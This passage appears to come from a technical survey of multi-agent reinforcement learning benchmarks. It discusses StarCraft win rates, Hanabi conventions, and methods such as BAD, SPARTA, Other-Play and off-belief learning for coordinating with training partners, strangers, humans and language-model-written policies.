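
The win rate is enough to answer question (b) only when it is close to 100%. No team can win more than 100% of its battles, so a team that wins 97.8% is at most 2.2 points below the best possible, apart from sampling error. The team that wins 66.5% of its Protoss battles could be up to 33.5 points below. Some of the random battles may be unwinnable for any team with such limited sight, so the best joint policy might win only 70% of them, or it might win nearly all. Training a controller that sees the whole map would not give a tighter limit, because that controller might also be far from optimal.

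Agents that act on little more than the current timestep can win some of these StarCraft battles, so even a perfect win rate would not show that a team can cope with private information.

A benchmark may be useful even if it is not a hard Dec-POMDP. Samvelyan and colleagues kept five easy maps as sanity checks for new code, and a method that fails on them probably has a bug. Agents still have to discover tactics such as concentrating their fire, and the harder maps test whether they can. Gorsane and colleagues add that small improvements can be easier to measure on fixed maps than on random ones, though they also want more work on generalisation. Many real teams may also face problems with little private information that matters.

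I think what a benchmark win rate shows depends on the claim being tested. A higher win rate on a fixed map is good evidence that a method searches or optimises better, but poor evidence that it helps agents infer what their teammates know, unless agents deprived of that information do clearly worse on the same map.

### Benchmarks now in use

SMAC and SMACv2 are still common benchmarks, often used together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that methods can overfit to SMAC's fixed maps, and that SMACv2 tests generalisation better but is still a game rather than a physical task.

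Newer variants mostly change the opponent or the information available to the agents. *MARPO* (2025) uses SMAC-Hard, in which the enemy switches at random between several scripts. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the battle fixed in SMAX and varies several aspects of the enemy's behaviour, which separates robustness to new opponents from robustness to new maps. Both address question (d). *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes SMAC-Comm, whose battles depend more on communication, and *HLSMAC* (2025) tests high-level strategy.

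Benchmarks of this kind now exist for teams of language models too. In the simplest task of *MASBench* (2026), two agents each get part of the information needed to answer a question and must exchange clues. In the hardest, agents move around a grid, see only their immediate surroundings and can message one teammate at a time, so they must decide what to remember, what to say and whom to tell.

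## Hanabi: agents that succeed only with their training partners

In the card game Hanabi, a team cannot score well unless its players inform one another, whereas a StarCraft team can win many battles while its agents ignore most of what they see. Hanabi players who trained together often share information in ways that nobody else understands. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a test of play with both familiar and unfamiliar partners.

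In Hanabi, two to five players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5, for 50 cards in all. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in one partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the team regains a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. The team loses a life when a player plays a card out of order, and the third such mistake ends the game with a score of 0. Otherwise the team scores a point for each card on the stacks, so a perfect score is 25, although some shuffles make that impossible.

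Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to reveal both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards the team needs, so good players use hints to convey more than their literal meaning.

### What one hint means

Suppose Alice and Bob have just started a two-player game, and Bob's newest card is his only red one. Alice gives him a hint that it is red. Bob sees no red cards in Alice's hand, so if he takes the hint literally, there is a 30% chance that his card is a 1 and he can play it. If they have agreed to hint at a colour only when the card is playable, the chance is 100%. If Alice instead uses red hints to mean "discard your oldest card", the chance is still 30%, and Bob will probably lose a life if he plays it.

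Bob's private history is the same in all three cases, and he can work out what to do only from Alice's policy. The hint's value therefore depends on a convention, an agreement about what an action means beyond its literal content.

Some conventions take several steps of reasoning. In a move called the finesse, one player gives a hint that will lead a second player to play a red 2 too early. A third player foresees this, concludes that the hint makes sense only if their own newest card is the red 1, and plays it first. The players get two cards played with one hint token, but only if everyone follows the reasoning.

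### A belief that both players can compute

Unlike the agents in the tiger problem, Hanabi players see one another's actions. The imaginary coordinator from the section on occupancy states can therefore observe those actions too, and its belief is a distribution over everyone's cards given the public information. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduces a learning method, BAD, based on this public belief.

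Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the two hands. Player 1 sees only $c_2$, so its decision rule $d$ maps each possible $c_2$ to an action. If everyone knows $d$ and sees player 1 take action $u$, the public belief $B$ becomes

$$B'(c_1,c_2)\propto\begin{cases}B(c_1,c_2)&\text{if } d(c_2)=u,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Player 2 learns about its own cards from player 1's choice because the update rules out every hand that would have led player 1 to choose differently.

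A two-player game can start with any of 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, far too many to track. BAD instead keeps a separate distribution for each of the ten cards, about 250 probabilities in total, and estimates the update from a few thousand sampled hands. This treats the cards as nearly independent, so the belief might place the only blue 5 in two positions at once. A further step reduces such errors by subtracting the cards that probably lie elsewhere.

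The number of decision rules is also a problem, since each rule picks one of 20 possible actions for each of the nearly 10 million hands a player might see. BAD uses a neural network that gives action probabilities for any one hand. The players share a random seed in advance, so each can work out what the other would have done with any hand.

BAD averaged 23.92 points under the rule that a third mistake reduces the score to 0. It also developed its own conventions. After a hint about red or yellow, the partner responded by playing its newest card more than 80% of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information players had about their own cards came from conventions, and the rest from literal hints and card counting.

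### Searching during the game

Search can also improve a trained policy during play. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) introduced SPARTA, which starts from a policy that all players know, the blueprint. In its simpler form, only one player searches. That player tracks the probability of each hand it could be holding, of which there are at most about 10 million. To choose an action, it samples hands from this distribution, simulates the rest of the game after each possible action with everyone following the blueprint, and takes the action with the highest average score.

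Players do poorly if both search this way independently, because each interprets the other's actions as if they came from the blueprint. The search has changed those actions, so both players form wrong beliefs. To search together, each player has to reproduce its partner's search for every hand the partner might have seen, which could multiply the computation by 10 million. SPARTA postpones this step until later hints have narrowed the possibilities, and falls back on the blueprint when too many remain.

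These are average scores for two players, starting from a hand-written program and two learned policies:

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written) | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| DQN (learned) | 23.45 | 24.30 | 24.49 |
| SAD (learned) | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

Most of the gain comes from letting one player search. With SmartBot, letting both players search on 86% of turns raised the score by another 0.27 points but took about 1,200 times as many simulated games.

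Lerer and colleagues prove that search with $N$ simulations per step lowers the expected score by at most $2T\Delta|A|/\sqrt N$, where $T$ is the length of the game, $\Delta$ the range of possible scores and $|A|$ the number of actions. For 65 turns, a range of 25 points, 20 actions and 10,000 simulations, the bound is 650 points, far more than the range of possible scores. The measured scores are therefore much better evidence that search helps in practice than the theorem is.

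Later work reduced the computation needed for search. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact belief with a learned approximation. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) adjusts the policy during play, because looking two moves ahead with SPARTA would mean comparing about 20²⁰ joint policies. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists the fine-tuning method's score of 24.62 as the best for two players.

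No joint policy can average more than 25 points, so that team is at most 0.38 points below the best possible average. This nearly answers question (b) for a team that stays together.

### The same agents with strangers

Self-play scores cannot answer question (d), so an evaluator also needs cross-play scores. Suppose there are $S$ separate training runs, and let $J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2)$ be the expected score when player 1 comes from run $i$ and player 2 from run $j$. The two averages are

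$$\mathrm{SP}=\frac1S\sum_i J(\pi_i^1,\pi_i^2),\qquad \mathrm{XP}=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2).$$

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that 12 teams trained by SAD, the strongest learning method at the time, averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one mixed pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

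Other-Play prevents agents from relying on arbitrary choices that a stranger could just as easily make differently. In one example, two people who cannot talk must each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 if they both pull the same one of the first nine, and 0.9 if they both pull the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 with their training partners, but two agents trained independently match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The tenth lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one both players can identify without prior agreement.

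The training objective expresses this idea as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, it shuffles the five colours. An agent cannot learn that red means "play your newest card" if its partner sees that red as blue in one game and as yellow in the next.

Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. It also raised the score of a version of SAD that learned to predict which of its cards were playable, from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores fell by no more than 0.04 points. But some arbitrary conventions survive the shuffling of colours because they work equally well however the colours are labelled. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

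### Learning to take hints literally

Off-belief learning removes conventions by controlling how agents interpret the past. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train a policy $\pi_1$ on the assumption that all earlier actions came from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, while all later ones will come from $\pi_1$. The value of a private history is then

$$V^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(h_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\pi_1}(s,h)\mid h_i,\pi_0\big].$$

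In the tiger problem, the value of a history depended on the team's past policy. Here $\pi_0$ replaces that policy and fixes the agent's belief in advance. That belief determines the right choice on the last turn, then on the turn before it, and so on back to the start. Hu and colleagues prove that in games where players take turns, this leads to a unique policy, provided that actions with similar values get similar probabilities, so independent runs should produce the same policy.

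If $\pi_0$ acts at random, an earlier hint conveys only its literal content. Agents still learn to give useful hints because they expect their partners to act on that content. Repeating the procedure with $\pi_1$ in place of $\pi_0$ produces second-level agents, which assume that hints came from someone trying to be helpful. Further levels add more reasoning of this kind.

A small game shows how communicating literally can lower a team's score. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet. Teams trained by self-play signal with the light and score 10, but about half use "on" to mean cat and half use it to mean dog, so agents paired with strangers average about 0. Agents trained with off-belief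 learning give up the 5 points to reveal the pet, and score 5 with any partner trained the same way.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues also paired their agents with a bot trained to imitate people:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitation bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

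At level 1, teams scored nearly 21 points without conventions. The next three levels together added about 3 points and hardly reduced compatibility between runs.

### Playing with people

In the Other-Play study, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, including points earned in games where the team lost all its lives. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents whose training differed only in the random seed, so its cross-play score poorly predicted its score with people.

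People also have difficulty playing with strangers. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired two agents designed around human play with a diverse group of players. Both agents did better with these players than human experts with more than 500 hours of experience did, although the experts did clearly better than the agents when their partners were also experts. Each individual group of players played few games, so the comparisons within groups are uncertain.

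Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) instead uses stand-ins for human players, trained on more than 147,000 games from an online Hanabi community. The stand-ins first learned to imitate the play in those games, then improved through self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitation. Entrants register in advance and get 1,000 games with the stand-ins through a server, which makes it harder to tailor an agent to the test.

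Off-belief learning led the first two-player results with 21.04 points and used no human games. Other-Play had a median of 19, but games that ended in 0 pulled its average down to 13.91. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when its instructions described the community's conventions, though it played only 100 games. An agent trained to play well with an imitation of people scored 19.41 with the 1,858 games available to entrants and 22.59 with the full collection. Two stand-ins for human partners scored 22.76 together, so an agent with enough data about its partners did nearly as well with them as they did with each other.

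The stand-ins only approximate human players. Their most likely move matched the human's 63% of the time in two-player games, and Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested them with human partners. They also represent a community with published conventions, so a beginner might play quite differently.

### Generalists and language models

Question (d) also covers changes in the number of players. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) introduced R3D2, which represents the game as text and can therefore train on games with different numbers of players. It applies what it learns in two-player games to games with up to five players.

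Language models have improved quickly at Hanabi. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them in January 2026. The best scored about 15, and more capable models also did better in cross-play. In November, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) had newer models write Hanabi policies as programs. Each model had two hours to write a program and test it by self-play, and the finished program then played without further help from the model.

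The table compares some of these programs with learned policies. The last two columns give scores with the challenge's human stand-ins and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows a basic set of the community's conventions:

| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play | Human stand-ins | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO, rewarded for varied actions | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
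| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same model, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The second row shows that cross-play between runs of one method can be misleading. Rewarding IPPO agents for varied actions almost eliminated the gap between self-play and cross-play, but the agents still scored only 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot. All the runs had settled on conventions that were compatible with each other but different from the bot's.

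The hybrid is a neural network trained by self-play and penalised for departing from a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote after reading the conventions. It scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than two copies of the bot score together (21.05). However, it had a description of the bot's conventions, which the first three policies did not. The language models also knew many of the conventions already, earning 83% to 89% of the available points when asked to recall them. Fable's score of 14.87 without instructions may partly reflect that knowledge, so it isn't clear how well the model would play with a community whose conventions nobody had written down.

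Cross-play between runs does seem adequate for the narrower purpose of predicting whether agents trained by the same method will work together across implementations. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether Other-Play agents remain compatible when their code differs in details such as the network type and the learning rate schedule. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, pairs from the same implementation averaged 4.89 and pairs from different ones averaged 4.85. They excluded 11 of the 22 implementations from this comparison because their self-play scores were too low. The result suggests that two laboratories using the same method could produce compatible agents, but the study did not test partners trained by another method.

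The choice of game also matters. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the original Tiny Hanabi, a toy version of the game, has only one optimal joint policy. Agents that find it will be compatible, so the paper changes the payoffs to create two equally good conventions and a safe alternative. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) uses a larger version with three colours and three ranks. In cross-play, ordinary IPPO agents lost much of their score, while agents trained to be cautious about their partners' behaviour lost less.

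### Does a team that stays together need cross-play?

Some agents will only ever work with the partners they trained with. Lerer and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that agents know their partners' policies exactly if one company builds all the self-driving cars or if robots work together in a factory. For such teams, the self-play score is the return that matters, and an arbitrary convention is as good as any other. Avoiding conventions altogether would lower such a team's Hanabi score by about 3 points.

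This argument holds as long as the team stays the same. But a company may replace one robot or update half its fleet before the rest, and a self-driving car shares the road with people and other companies' cars. In Hanabi, replacing one member of a SAD team with an agent from another training run lowers the expected score from about 24 to less than 3.

How much a team should give up for compatibility depends on how often its members will play with strangers. In the game with the pet, the light earns 10 with a familiar partner and about 0 on average with a stranger, while showing Bob the pet always earns 5. The light is therefore better only if fewer than half the games are with strangers. In Hanabi the loss can be much smaller, since Other-Play lowered self-play scores by at most 0.04 points.

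Replacing an agent with one from an unrelated run may also be a harsher test than a typical update. An agent that continues training from its old policy may keep most of its conventions, so the team's score may drop only slightly. An evaluator can check this before release by pairing the new version with the old one, trying each version in each seat, and measuring the score.
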